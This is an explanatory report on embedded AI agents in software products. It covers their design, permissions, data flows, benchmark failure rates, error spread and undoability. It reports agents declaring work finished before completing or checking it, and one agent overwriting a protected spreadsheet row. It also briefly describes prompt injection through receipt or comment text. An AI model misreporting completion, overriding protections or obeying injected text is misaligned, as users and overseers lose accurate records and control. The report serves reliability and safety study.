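# Safety and reliability of AI agents embedded in live software products

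## What is an AI agent embedded in a software product?

An embedded agent is an AI agent that a software vendor builds into its own product, where it can act in a user's account. The user types or speaks a request, usually in a side panel, and the agent carries it out with the product's own forms, buttons and functions. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses the steps. Another company, the model provider, often owns and runs that model, so four parties can affect what the agent does: the vendor, the customer (the organisation that buys the product), the user and the model provider.

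Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, includes such an agent, called Cowork. According to Microsoft's *Application card*, Cowork sends emails, schedules meetings, posts in Teams and edits files on the user's behalf. Spataro (2026) announced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* on 17 November that Home, a screen that combines Cowork with ordinary chat, was generally available. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, says its Agentforce agents for employees are available in Salesforce itself, in Slack and on the phone.

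Smaller firms sell the agent as a ready-made layer that other vendors add to their products. Tandem's agent reads the page and clicks through it. *Fluidworks*, a launch listing by David, describes one that also talks. Pillar offers an open-source version that calls functions the host product has registered. These descriptions come from the sellers, so they are decent evidence of how the agents are designed but very little evidence of how well they work.

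### Chatbots, scripts and agents the user brings along

A help chatbot only answers questions. When a user asks how to claim a train fare, it explains which tab to open, and the user files the claim. If the answer is wrong, the user has a chance to notice before anything changes.

A script acts by following steps that somebody wrote or recorded beforehand, and it can branch only in ways its author thought of. An agent chooses each step based on what it has just observed. Tandem's *An AI agent that sees what users see & acts for them* describes this with the slogan "No predefined scripts". In practice, the distinction is less clear. Under David's listing, Fluidworks explains that it first builds a map of every screen from a test login and five short walkthrough videos, and the agent then uses that map to navigate.

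Most published research tests general computer-use agents, which operate any software through its on-screen interface. The user supplies such an agent, and the software's vendor may not know it is there. An embedded agent works in a smaller range of software, and the vendor who builds it knows that software. The vendor can therefore tell the agent what each field means, give it one function that replaces five clicks, or withhold a dangerous function. Findings about how a model misreads a form probably apply to embedded agents too, but findings about getting lost between a browser, a terminal and a file manager apply much less.

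Some products are borderline cases. Cowork works across several Microsoft applications, and Pillar says outside agents can reuse the functions a product has registered with it.

### One cycle

In a hypothetical expenses product, a user in Lisbon asks the product's agent, in Portuguese, to file a travel claim for €1.250,00 (€1,250.00 in English notation). A photo of the receipt is already in the user's account.

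1. **Observe.** The vendor's software collects the current state of the page: a list of old claims, some half-finished drafts, a button for a new claim.
2. **Choose.** It sends this to the model together with the request, a record of earlier steps and a list of permitted actions. The model returns one structured request, in effect "click New claim".
3. **Act.** The vendor's software performs the click. The model has no hands on the page; it only produces the request.
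4. **Observe again.** A form has appeared, so the software reads it and the cycle restarts, now with an amount field to fill.

The fourth step also checks whether the third worked, such as whether the field accepted the value or an error message appeared. Tandem's *Building an in-app AI agent*, a guide for product teams, describes every step as wait, check, act. For example, a dropdown opens, its options load late, and choosing one makes a new field appear. A travel claim might take a dozen rounds of this process.

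Checking takes time, and vendors are under pressure to make agents respond quickly. Tandem tells product teams that a three-second response "feels broken". AI Engineer's explainer *Computer Use* cites a June 2025 test by Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang in which planning and reflection took roughly 75–94% of a computer-use agent's running time. The models in that test are now old, so the exact share may no longer hold, but it shows why a vendor in a hurry would be tempted to cut those steps.

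Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of research on computer-use agents, put the choosing step in formal terms. They write the agent as a policy, π(a_t | h_t, o_t, g, c). A policy is a rule for picking the next action, in general by giving each possible action a probability, and the vertical bar reads "given". The symbols are:

- **a_t**, the action at step t, drawn from the set of actions the software makes available. Here, clicking "New claim".
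- **h_t**, the agent's internal state, meaning what it carries over from earlier steps. By the sixth step this should include the fact that it has already filled in the amount.
- **o_t**, the observation at step t: whatever the agent has just read of the page.
- **g**, the user's goal, a filed travel claim for €1.250,00.
- **c**, the constraints. Say the user wants the receipt attached and the old drafts left alone.

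The observation o_t is only part of the product's true state. Chen and colleagues stress that relevant facts may be hidden, late or out of date, as when a permission prompt appears after the agent has formed its plan.

The other consequence is that the formula does not enforce the constraints c. The policy's choice depends on them, but it can still give some probability to an action that breaks them. Chen and colleagues worry about this in long tasks, where an agent told to "draft, do not send" may lose the instruction after dozens of steps and continue without any visible problem. A guarantee has to come from the set of available actions or from the software that executes them.

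The vendor also decides how much history h_t holds. Tandem points out that a vendor cannot send the whole history to the model at every turn, and that careless trimming drops the goal the user stated three messages ago. Microsoft limits Cowork's memory to a single conversation.

### What the agent can read

An observation channel is whatever the agent reads to learn the state of the product. Each of the four common channels misses part of that state. The first three rows below draw mainly on AI Engineer and Tandem.

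| Channel | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The page as the user sees it, including text inside images | Anything outside the visible area, the options in a closed dropdown, whether a field is required |
| Page structure (the browser's internal tree of elements, or DOM) | Every element, its position in the hierarchy, the values in the fields | Text inside images; it also contains hidden elements that the user cannot see |
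| Accessibility tree (the description of a page that screen readers use) | Each control's role, name, value and condition | Elements whose makers never labelled them properly, and much of the visual layout |
| Data returned by a function | The record as the server holds it | What the user is looking at, and any field the function's author left out |

None of the first three shows whether the Lisbon claim has been saved, because a field can display €1.250,00 before the product saves anything. To find out whether the claim exists, the agent has to reload the record or query the server.

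Tandem argues that page structure is the only channel that works in production, because screenshots are slow and expensive and yield pixel positions that stop being valid when the window changes size. Tandem sells an agent that reads page structure, so its claim warrants some skepticism. Chen and colleagues find that no channel is best in every respect. Page structure gives precision where a page exposes it reliably but fails where the page is drawn as graphics or streamed from elsewhere, so many systems combine channels.

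The argument for using page structure is stronger for an embedded agent than for a computer-use agent, because the vendor wrote the page and can keep its structure clean. But structure is not enough for the receipt, which is a photograph. The page structure reveals little more than that an image is there, so the agent needs to look at pixels to compare the claimed amount with the printed total.

These channels also don't separate the user's wishes from other people's words. A comment on a claim or text on a receipt reaches the model in the same stream as everything else, so the agent can mistake it for an instruction and follow it, which is called prompt injection.

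### What the agent can do

Agents act either through clicks and keystrokes or by calling named functions. Clicks work on nearly anything with an interface, but the agent has to choose the right element. If a page lists twenty drafts, each with an "Edit" button, the agent can't tell from the label alone which draft a button belongs to.

If the agent works from screenshots, it also has to translate a point in the image into a point on the page. AI Engineer gives the conversion: divide the image coordinate by the scale of the image, then add the position where the captured area begins. For a capture that starts at (100, 80) on the page and has half a pixel of image for each unit of page, the image point (120, 60) becomes

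x = 100 + 120/0.5 = 340, y = 80 + 60/0.5 = 200.

Even if the arithmetic is correct, the click can miss its target. If a banner loads before the click and pushes the form down by 80 units, (340, 200) will fall on a different part of the page.

The expenses vendor could instead give the agent a function such as create_claim, which takes a type, amount, currency and receipt and files the claim in one call. Chen and colleagues note that such calls are faster and easier to log, but that each one carries more authority, so a single mistake has wider effects. If the agent passes the wrong amount, the user won't see a half-filled form where they could catch the error.

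A lot depends on where the vendor ends each function. In Pillar's example, a bank customer types "send $200 to my cleaners". The agent calls one function to search the recipients and another to fill in the transfer form, then stops so the customer can review and confirm. This design restrains the agent by limiting its available actions, which is more reliable than giving the model an instruction.

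Most vendors will want both channels. Tandem recommends that agents call functions to create and change data, and click visibly through the interface when the user should learn it or watch what happens. It also recommends deliberately choosing a rule for each type of action.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

When the Lisbon user logs in, the product opens a session with that person's permissions, and the agent acts through the same session. Salesforce describes its employee agents as "logged in as the person they're helping", and Microsoft says Cowork works strictly within the user's existing permissions. In this report, "session authority" means the permissions an agent holds through the user's session.

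Vendors present this as a safety feature, and it does offer some protection. Pillar says its agent "can't do anything the user can't do". An agent that obeys that rule will not open a colleague's payslip if the user could not. But the agent also gets permissions that have nothing to do with the train fare. The Lisbon user can presumably delete drafts, change the bank account that receives reimbursements and, if they manage a team, approve other people's claims, and the agent can do the same while it works. AI Engineer uses the security term "ambient authority" for power that comes with the session and that nobody granted for the task. The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its present task requires.

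Vendors can give an agent fewer permissions than the person it works for, or more. Microsoft says Cowork cannot delete files or folders in Microsoft's OneDrive and SharePoint file stores, even though the person it works for often can. *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, the documentation for ServiceNow's widely used platform for IT and office workflows, describes two arrangements. By default, the agent takes on the identity and roles of whoever started it. It can also run as a dedicated "AI user" with its own roles, which ServiceNow says is necessary when the agent needs privileges that the person lacks. Pillar's reassurance does not hold for an agent running as an AI user, because a junior employee could start an agent that does something they have no right to do themselves. Role masking, ServiceNow's tool for trimming an agent's roles, does not apply to AI users.

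An agent with session authority sends requests to the server under the user's login. Unless the vendor labels those requests, anyone reconstructing events later cannot tell from the server's records whether the user or the agent filed a claim.

### Where the data goes

The user's request goes to the vendor, which adds context and sends both to the model provider. The answer comes back the same way. In Microsoft's description of Copilot, the user enters a prompt in an application, Copilot looks up relevant emails, chats and documents that the user is allowed to see, and the language model receives the prompt with that material attached. An agent repeats this process for each step it asks the model to choose.

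Tandem notes that an agent can read the page and perform clicks within the user's browser, and advises sending the model a description of the page instead of its raw structure. Passwords and login tokens should never reach the model. An outside provider usually processes whatever context the model does receive. For the Lisbon claim, that could include the old claims listed beside the form. Capturing sensitive data that is on the screen but not needed for the task is called incidental exposure.

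Contracts mostly determine what the provider may do with the data. Salesforce sends prompts through a gateway to outside models such as OpenAI's, and its *Trust Layer* page cites agreements under which such providers retain none of the data. The providers still receive the data, however, and Salesforce says that data masking, which would hide sensitive details before sending, is currently disabled for agents.

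Microsoft's arrangements show how complicated this gets for European users. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, processes Copilot data as a subprocessor, a firm that handles data on the vendor's behalf and under the vendor's terms. Microsoft excludes those models from its EU Data Boundary, the commitment to keep European customers' data in the region, so it switches them off by default in the EU and the UK. Microsoft also documents a separate setting for Anthropic models in Excel, PowerPoint and Word, which is on by default for European customers who joined after 25 March 2026, so a European administrator has to check both settings. The independent analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) adds that the data goes to Anthropic's data centres, mainly in the United States.

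The user may not know which provider is involved. Spataro explains that Copilot's automatic setting picks a model for each task, and the available models include OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Since November 2026, the setting can also split one complex Cowork request among several models working side by side, a feature Microsoft (2026) has released to early-access customers. A product that rents its agent from a firm like Tandem may involve one more company.

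### Where a failure starts

With this many parts and parties, the place where something goes wrong is often not the place where it started. Chen and colleagues built a framework around that distinction. One half divides the agent into three layers: perception (working out what is on the page), decision (choosing a step that still serves the goal) and execution (carrying it out with real permissions). The other half follows the agent through four stages of its life:

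- **Creation**, when training gives the model its habits.
- **Deployment**, when someone connects the model to real tools, sessions and permissions.
- **Operation**, when it works on live tasks.
- **Maintenance**, when the model, the product and everything around them keep changing after release.

They assign a failure to the earliest stage at which it entered or at which someone could still have prevented it.

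Suppose the Lisbon claim ends up in the system as €1.25. The error becomes visible in operation, but it may have come from another stage. It could have entered at creation, if the model learned its number formats mostly from English text, or at deployment, if the vendor wrote a create_claim function that accepts the amount as free text and treats the point as a decimal mark. It could also be a maintenance failure, if an update last week changed how the amount field parses the agent's input. Retraining the model would help only in the first case.

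Chen and colleagues describe the framework as a heuristic lens, not a causal theory, and designed it for general computer-use agents. It applies fairly well to embedded agents, and in their case the stages have recognisable owners. The model provider is largely responsible for creation, and the vendor for deployment, with some settings left to the customer's administrators. Maintenance should be easier than for a computer-use agent, since the same vendor controls both the page and the agent and can test them together. That advantage shrinks when the agent is a rented layer, because the expenses vendor can redesign its claim form without telling the firm whose agent fills it in.

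## How often do these agents fail, and how does one error spread?

The most detailed public figures on failure come from general computer-use agents, so they apply only partly to embedded agents. The main source is *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues that tests AI agents on 108 long office and professional workflows. One workflow is an expenses claim, so the benchmark is unusually close to the Lisbon example. But its agents operate a whole desktop from screenshots, using software that no vendor has prepared for them.

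### How OSWorld 2.0 works

These workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as tasks in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls (each a request for an action such as a click) per task, while tasks in the original took about 30 steps.

The researchers built 31 replica websites, including an inbox, a bank, a team chat and an expenses portal, and filled them with the records of invented users. Some tasks change while the agent works because a new email or chat message arrives. In others, a document is missing or two records conflict, and the agent has to ask the user, played by a second model that answers from a fixed set of facts.

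Software then compares the final state of the files and websites with a checklist, which has 27.25 items on average, regardless of the route the agent took. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, the strict score is the share of tasks in which every item passes, and the partial score is the average fraction of items passed. Ordinary code does most of the checking. A model judges the rest, such as whether an email suits its context, and those judgments make up 11.53% of the total score.

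At launch in June 2026, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.8, run at maximum reasoning effort and allowed to batch several actions into one turn. Its strict score was 20.6% and its partial score was 54.8%, compared with 13.0% and 49.5% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on a cleaned-up version of the original OSWorld, so the longer tasks revealed many failures that the short ones had missed.

The gap between the strict and partial scores matters a lot for a product that handles money. In the expenses task, the agent has to claim back a researcher's costs for attending a conference and giving a talk. Yuan and colleagues describe one run in which the agent took 493 steps across five applications, submitted a report with five expense lines and earned a partial score of 0.76. It entered the wrong location for the daily allowance and left a few images out of the attachments, so an accounts department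 would probably send the claim back. The strict score is the better guide for an embedded agent that submits things, while the partial score is more useful for one that prepares a draft for the user to finish.

In the launch scores, 20.6% of tasks earned full credit and the average was 54.8%, so the unfinished tasks earned (54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6), or about 43% of their credit on average.

### What newer models score

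Scores have risen quickly since June, but the published numbers come from different versions of the test. The table groups the main scores by test conditions.

| Model | Conditions | Strict | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0, June release, official settings | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OSWorld 2.0, lower Snorkel AI row | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OSWorld 2.0, higher Snorkel AI row | 44.3% | 77.7% |
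| Claude Fable 5.1 | OSWorld 2.0, August release, modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0, August release, offline subset | not given | 72.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | OSWorld 2.0, August release, offline subset | not given | 69.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | OSWorld 2.1, offline set | not given | 89.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | OSWorld 2.1, offline set | not given | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.1, offline set | not given | 79.5% |

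The two Opus 5 rows come from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, as of 5 December 2026, run by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark. Both rows have the same model, effort setting and batching, and the leaderboard doesn't explain the gap of 13 percentage points. With 108 tasks, chance alone gives a 31% score a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it seems more likely that the runs used different releases or other settings. Steel.dev, which tracks many of the published OSWorld 2.0 results and their test conditions, identifies the lower row as Snorkel AI's own run with a limit of 500 steps. It also warns that the June and August releases differ in both tasks and grading. The best strict score has therefore risen from about a fifth to somewhere between 31% and 44%.

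The Fable 5.1 figure is not comparable with those rows because Anthropic changed some of the tasks and grading before reporting it with the model's *System Card* (2026) on 1 September. Opus 5 has a partial score of 75.4% in a copy of Anthropic's comparison table on Tabbit, a secondary site, against 70.6% in Anthropic's earlier run of the same model. The changes may therefore have raised scores by roughly five points.

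OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement uses only the tasks that work without internet access. On that subset, Astra scored 72.6%, compared with 70.2% for Opus 5 and 65.7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon's 69.2% is slightly inflated because it is the best of three runs.

The newest results use another version, OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November with *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists scores of 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Opus 5.5 and 83.5% for Fable 5.1. These scores can be compared with each other but not with the 2.0 scores. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scores 72.6% on one offline set and 79.5% on the other.

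An 89% partial score also does not mean that 89% of the work is finished. Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9% when it completed only 41.7% of tasks. By the arithmetic above, its unfinished tasks earned about 62% of the available credit, compared with 43% for the launch leader. The remaining failures look more like finished work, which helps users who check the result but can mislead those who only glance at it.

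The nearest figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a different test, Agents' Last Exam, which is a set of long professional tasks. Snorkel AI lists the model first on version 1.1 with 47.5%, just ahead of Fable 5.2 with 46.9%. The test is less about operating an interface. Yuan and colleagues found that only 34% of its public tasks named graphical software as the main tool.

Tests on business workflows are closer to an embedded agent's job. On one of these, AutomationBench, Anthropic reports scores of 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 42.5% for Opus 5.5. Scores there have also risen quickly, from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI. Snorkel AI's tests by line of business are harder. The best first-attempt success rate is 18.4% on revenue operations, where the agent has to respect controls and update business records, 25.1% on finance and 30.5%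 on insurance underwriting. A vendor that tunes an agent to its own product should beat these figures on routine requests, but none of the tests measures by how much.

Agents in live products may also do worse than these scores suggest, because most of the scores come from models at their highest effort. The Opus 4.8 run cost about $72 per task, and GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task. A vendor that worries about three-second delays will not run its agent this way. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Opus 5 at low effort has a strict score of 22.3% in one row and 18.8% in another, about half of what it reaches at maximum effort. However, product tasks are much shorter than these workflows, which should make failures less likely.

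### Average success and consistency

Suppose the Lisbon user files one claim a week, and the agent gets 90% of claims right on average. If each attempt is independent, the chance that the agent gets all of the next eight claims right is 0.9^8, or 43%.

The usual name for this quantity is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced it in *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents that call functions in simulated shop and airline systems. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, they estimate

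pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

and average the result over all tasks. C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successful ones, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k from all n. With nine successes in ten attempts and k = 2, that gives 36/45, or 80%. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, succeeded on all eight attempts in fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks. The model is long out of date, but the drop from one attempt to eight is still worth measuring.

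The similarly named pass@k measures almost the opposite, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits programming, where a developer can run tests on eight attempts and keep the one that works. It isn't useful for expenses, because an agent that files eight claims to get one right has also filed seven wrong ones.

You can't calculate pass^k from an average score alone. Take two agents that both succeed 90% of the time. One has a 90% chance on every task, so its pass^8 is 43%. The other always succeeds on nine types of task and always fails on the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is far easier to manage because the vendor can find the type of task it fails on and stop offering it. The first agent fails at random, so a successful demonstration is weak evidence that it will succeed on the same task a week later.

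OSWorld 2.0's headline scores do not separate these cases. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic averaged five runs for its Opus 5 result. Averaging makes the score more precise, but a customer would also want to know how many tasks the agent completed in all five runs.

### How errors accumulate

The same arithmetic applies inside a single task. Let e be the chance that any one step goes wrong, and assume that every error is fatal and that steps are independent. The agent succeeds only if it gets through all n steps, so

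P(success) = (1 − e)^n.

If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step (e = 1%), its success rate is 74% at 30 steps, the length of a task in the original OSWorld, and 4% at 318 steps. Its results on short tests would therefore be a poor guide to its performance on long tasks.

Now let the agent notice and repair a share r of its errors before they do damage. Only the remaining errors count, so the chance of a fatal error per step falls to e(1 − r):

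P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))^n.

| Steps | No repair | Half repaired | 90% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 89% | 94% | 99% |
| 30 | 74% | 86% | 97% |
| 318 | 4% | 20% | 73% |

All three columns use e = 1%. The row for 12 steps corresponds roughly to the travel claim. Repair raises the success rate only slightly there, but greatly at 318 steps. Checking adds steps that can also fail. But even if it doubled the count to 636 steps, with the same risk at each one, the success rate would still be 53% with a 90% repair rate.

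The formula also gives the error rate an agent needs to reach a target success rate. To finish 90% of 318-step tasks, an agent can make only about one unrepaired error per 3,000 steps. Vendors of embedded agents can more easily reduce n, the number of steps. If a create_claim function replaces ten clicks, the agent has one chance to fail instead of ten, although that one call matters more than any single click did.

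Yuan and colleagues divided each run into five-step windows and labelled what the agent was doing in each. Recovery and repair together took less than 7% of the effort for every model they examined. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and roughly 3% on repair. This doesn't measure r directly, because an agent that rarely erred would also spend little time on repairs. But these agents failed most tasks, so the low figure seems more likely to reflect errors they left unrepaired. At least some repeated, unproductive retrying appeared in 91% of Opus 4.7's runs. The agents do try again when something visibly breaks, but they often learn too little from the attempt to fix the problem.

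### Where the formula breaks down

Independence between steps is a convenient assumption, and it fails in at least two directions.

An agent's earlier errors can make later ones more likely. Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a long series of simple additions, along with the plan and all the numbers, so that the models only had to execute. They then planted different shares of wrong answers in the record of earlier steps. The more errors a model saw in its own history, the worse it did on the next step. Larger models were also affected, but models that reasoned before answering largely were not. Today's agents mostly reason, so the effect may be weaker now. A related problem appears in OSWorld 2.0, where agents build an early decision into their plan and often keep to it despite later evidence against it. Where this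 happens, e rises during the task and the formula underestimates the chance of failure.

Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose half of all tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk per step. The average risk is still 1%, but the success rate at 318 steps is now about 50% instead of 4%, because the safe half always succeeds. Using a single average for e therefore underestimates the success rate on long tasks.

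Ord argued for something close to the simple formula in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Using results on software and research tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, he found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the data fairly well. Each agent then has a half-life, T, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and

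P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

for a task that takes a person t minutes. An agent with a half-life of two hours would be 90% reliable only on tasks of up to about 18 minutes. So a vendor who reads that an agent "can do two-hour tasks" should be thinking of much shorter ones for anything that has to work.

Ord's rule may not hold for computer use. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people under 45 minutes. Even if all of those took the full 45 minutes, a constant failure rate would predict a success rate of at most 0.24^2, or about 6%, on tasks of 90 minutes or more. GPT-5.5 actually completed 16.7% of the tasks between 90 and 137 minutes, 4.8% of those between 137 and 163 minutes, and none of the longer ones. The last group had only 17 tasks, so a true success rate as high as 16% could still have produced no successes.

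Yuan and colleagues conclude that trends from software tasks transfer only partly. Of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour, 44% were hard for agents and only 11% were easy. A short task can still demand fast reactions or careful looking, and its length is a poor predictor of those demands. A vendor should therefore test an embedded agent on each type of request in its own product before enabling that type, because an estimate based on a general benchmark score and task length could be too high or too low.

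### Acting on a screen that has changed

In one short task, the agent must select a hotel suite in Paris on a replica booking site while a promotional pop-up drifts across the page, covering part of it. The agent takes a screenshot, locates the close button and clicks, but the pop-up has already moved and the click misses. Yuan and colleagues say that more reasoning cannot solve the problem, because the agent read the page correctly when it took the screenshot. More reasoning may even make the problem worse, because the pop-up keeps moving while the agent reasons. Some runs did get past the pop-up, one of them by bypassing the interface.

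An observation is stale if it was correct when the agent made it but wrong by the time the agent used it. Stale observations are less of a problem for an embedded agent than for one that works from screenshots. An embedded agent can click an element by its identity in the page structure, even if the element has moved, and the vendor can turn off its own pop-ups while the agent works.

Stale data is harder to avoid. The agent may read that a claim is still a draft, spend twenty seconds thinking, and then edit it after the user's manager has approved it in another window. Chen and colleagues use the security term "time-of-check/time-of-use" for failures like this, where a short delay separates the check from the action. The standard defence in databases is to give each record a version number. The agent sends back the number it read, and the server rejects the edit if the number has since changed,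 so the agent has to read the record again. This check runs on the vendor's server, so it works regardless of how confident the model is.

### Missing the message that changes the task

In another workflow, the agent helps an accountant prepare the month's purchase orders. The manager has posted the budget limits and approved vendors in the team chat. While the agent is reading the requests, it receives a notification that the marketing team may have its camera after all. Later the manager corrects two earlier mistakes, raising the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and naming a different hardware vendor, so some lines that were right ten minutes earlier are now wrong.

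Agents failed this task in different ways. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one late approval. MiniMax M3 picked up most of the early rules and some of the corrections, then wrote rejected purchases into the form. According to Yuan and colleagues, in all these runs the agents treated incoming messages as background noise and did not update their picture of the task.

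The vendor of an embedded agent could solve part of this by having the product interrupt the agent whenever a relevant record changes, but that works only for changes inside the product. If the manager at the Lisbon firm announces a new travel limit in Slack, an agent inside the expenses product may have no way to see it, while a general computer-use agent has the notification on its screen. An embedded agent's narrower view could therefore be a disadvantage here, largely regardless of the model's skill.

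### Finishing without checking

In the expenses run that scored 0.76, the agent did most of the checking but still submitted a wrong claim. It read the account codes in the travel policy, compared receipts with bank charges and took the employee number from an old report, but then lost track of details over hundreds of steps. Yuan and colleagues attribute much of this to how agents remember the task. They keep its state in compressed notes or in their own reasoning, and exact values get lost.

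The researchers had a model label the behaviour in each run, and people verified the labels. In 80% of Opus 4.7's runs and 83% of GPT-5.5's, the agent stopped or declared the job done before finishing important work or checking the result well enough. This is worse for the user than a crash, because a crash is at least easy to notice.

Checking also helps less than the formula suggests when the same misunderstanding affects both the action and the check. Suppose the agent reads €1.250,00 as €1.25. It enters 1.25, rereads the field, finds 1.25 and moves on. The repair rate r for that error is close to zero, no matter how often the agent checks. Catching the error requires a different source, such as the total printed on the receipt or a rule in the product that flags a €1.25 international train fare.

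Agents can be good at catching errors and asking about them when they compare sources. In a visa application task, Opus 4.7 filled in nine questionnaires, then noticed that the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000 but the programme cost $18,000. It asked the user for a new certificate before submitting, while weaker agents submitted the application incomplete. Asking before submission is one of the easiest ways to fix an error, but only six of the 108 tasks test whether an agent knows when to ask, so the scores for that skill are rough.

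### From one wrong record to many

OSWorld 2.0 prepares a fresh workspace for every task, so an error in one task cannot affect the next, as it could in a live product that keeps its records. Chen and colleagues point out that a chatbot's mistake often remains text, while the same mistake in live software can become a persistent misconfiguration. Claims about how far such errors spread in real products still rest mostly on reasoning from how the products work.

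Return to the Lisbon claim, and suppose this time that the amount is right but the agent chooses the wrong cost centre, the code that tells the company which department pays. The product saves the last cost centre used as the user's default. The error can then spread as follows:

1. The next claim opens with the wrong code already filled in. The agent sees a completed field and has no reason to touch it.
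2. A month later the agent looks at old claims to find the user's details, much as the benchmark's expenses agent did. Now the default and the history agree, so a comparison between them confirms the error.
3. The manager approves the claims. The amounts are right, the receipts match, and the code is the same as last time.
4. Overnight the product exports approved claims to the accounting system, which charges the wrong department. A budget report copies the totals.

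Nobody in this case has a reason to complain. The user gets the correct €1,250.00, and the department that should have paid is pleased, though it may not notice. With the €1.25 claim, the user would see the shortfall on payday. Errors that immediately cost someone money tend to surface quickly, and the errors that spread furthest are probably those that leave everyone satisfied for a while.

If someone has a probability d of spotting the mistake in each affected claim, it will take an average of 1/d claims to expose it, including the one where it is spotted. With d = 5%, that is 20 claims. The real number is likely to be higher because d falls with repetition: a reviewer who has approved the same code six times is more likely to accept it the seventh time.

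The permissions of the agent's session limit how far an error can spread. A wrong code saved as an ordinary user's default affects only that user's claims, but if the user is an administrator, the agent might save it as the default for the whole company. With 400 employees each filing two claims a month, that could put the wrong code on as many as 800 claims before the month's accounts close. Correcting the default afterwards doesn't change the claims already filed or their copies in the accounting system, which must be corrected separately.

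The same error can also affect many unrelated customers at once. Human mistakes in expense claims vary because different people misunderstand different things, but every customer of the expenses vendor uses the same agent, with the same model and instructions. If a model update makes the agent choose the first cost centre in a list more often, it may do so in every account on the same morning. Each company would see too few odd claims to notice a pattern, and only the vendor could see them all.

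## Can the agent's mistakes be undone?

If a wrong default has spread to 800 claims and the company has already sent a client an invoice based on them, part of the damage is outside its control. Actions fall into three classes, according to how far anyone can reverse them:

- A **reversible** action leaves nothing behind once someone restores the old state. The agent changes the amount in a draft claim, and the user changes it back.
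- A **compensable** action stays done, but a later action offsets it. The company pays a claim twice, and the employee returns the second payment.
- An **irreversible** action has effects that nothing can offset. The agent emails a confidential salary list to a supplier, and deleting the message doesn't make the supplier forget it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a study of agent actions and their recovery, sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the old state in full. The person or agent doing the repair must be able to write it back without anyone else's help. Finally, no outside party can have seen or acted on the changed state. A draft claim meets all three conditions. A filed claim fails the second if only the manager can send it back, and it fails the third once the manager has acted on it.

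They also rated 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they rated 115 irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable. These ratings are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance and agreed with about half. In 67 of the 73 disagreements, Sufi moved the tool to a class that is harder to undo.

### What decides the class

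The same action can belong to different classes in different products, or even within one product. Until April 2026, customers of the cloud hosting company Railway had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a storage volume if they made it in the dashboard, but a deletion made through the programming interface took effect at once, as Abdelwahab explains in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

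Waghmare and Sufi found similar differences when they closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text from a rich editor was lost in all three. If the page had saved each keystroke locally, the whole text came back every time. An expenses vendor can therefore make closing the tab reversible by adding autosave.

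*NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that takes natural language, proposes that every function come with an undo routine. Each reply would include an "undo context" stating the deadline for undoing the action and any limits, such as being able to cancel a cloud service order but not refund it. If one function calls others, the earliest deadline would apply to the whole chain.

Undo deadlines matter because errors are often noticed late. If an employee files two claims a month and a wrong cost centre goes unnoticed for 20 claims, the error will have been repeated for ten months, and a 48-hour undo window will be almost useless. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on interrupting agents, treats the share of a task that can be rolled back as a property of the task's tools, known before the task begins. That share is useful for planning, but it is a best case, because less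 can be rolled back as undo windows close and other people build on the result.

### Version history and snapshots

Version history keeps every earlier value of a record, so the product can restore one field without changing anything else. A snapshot copies an entire file, database or project at one moment. Restoring a snapshot can repair damage that nobody has traced to a particular record, but it also discards any changes made since the snapshot was taken.

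Waghmare and Sufi tested whether an agent's change to a file could be undone after a second writer had edited the file. Restoring the whole file to its original version erased the later edit in every test. A three-way merge, which compared the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's change and kept the later edit when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file as it was for a person to decide.

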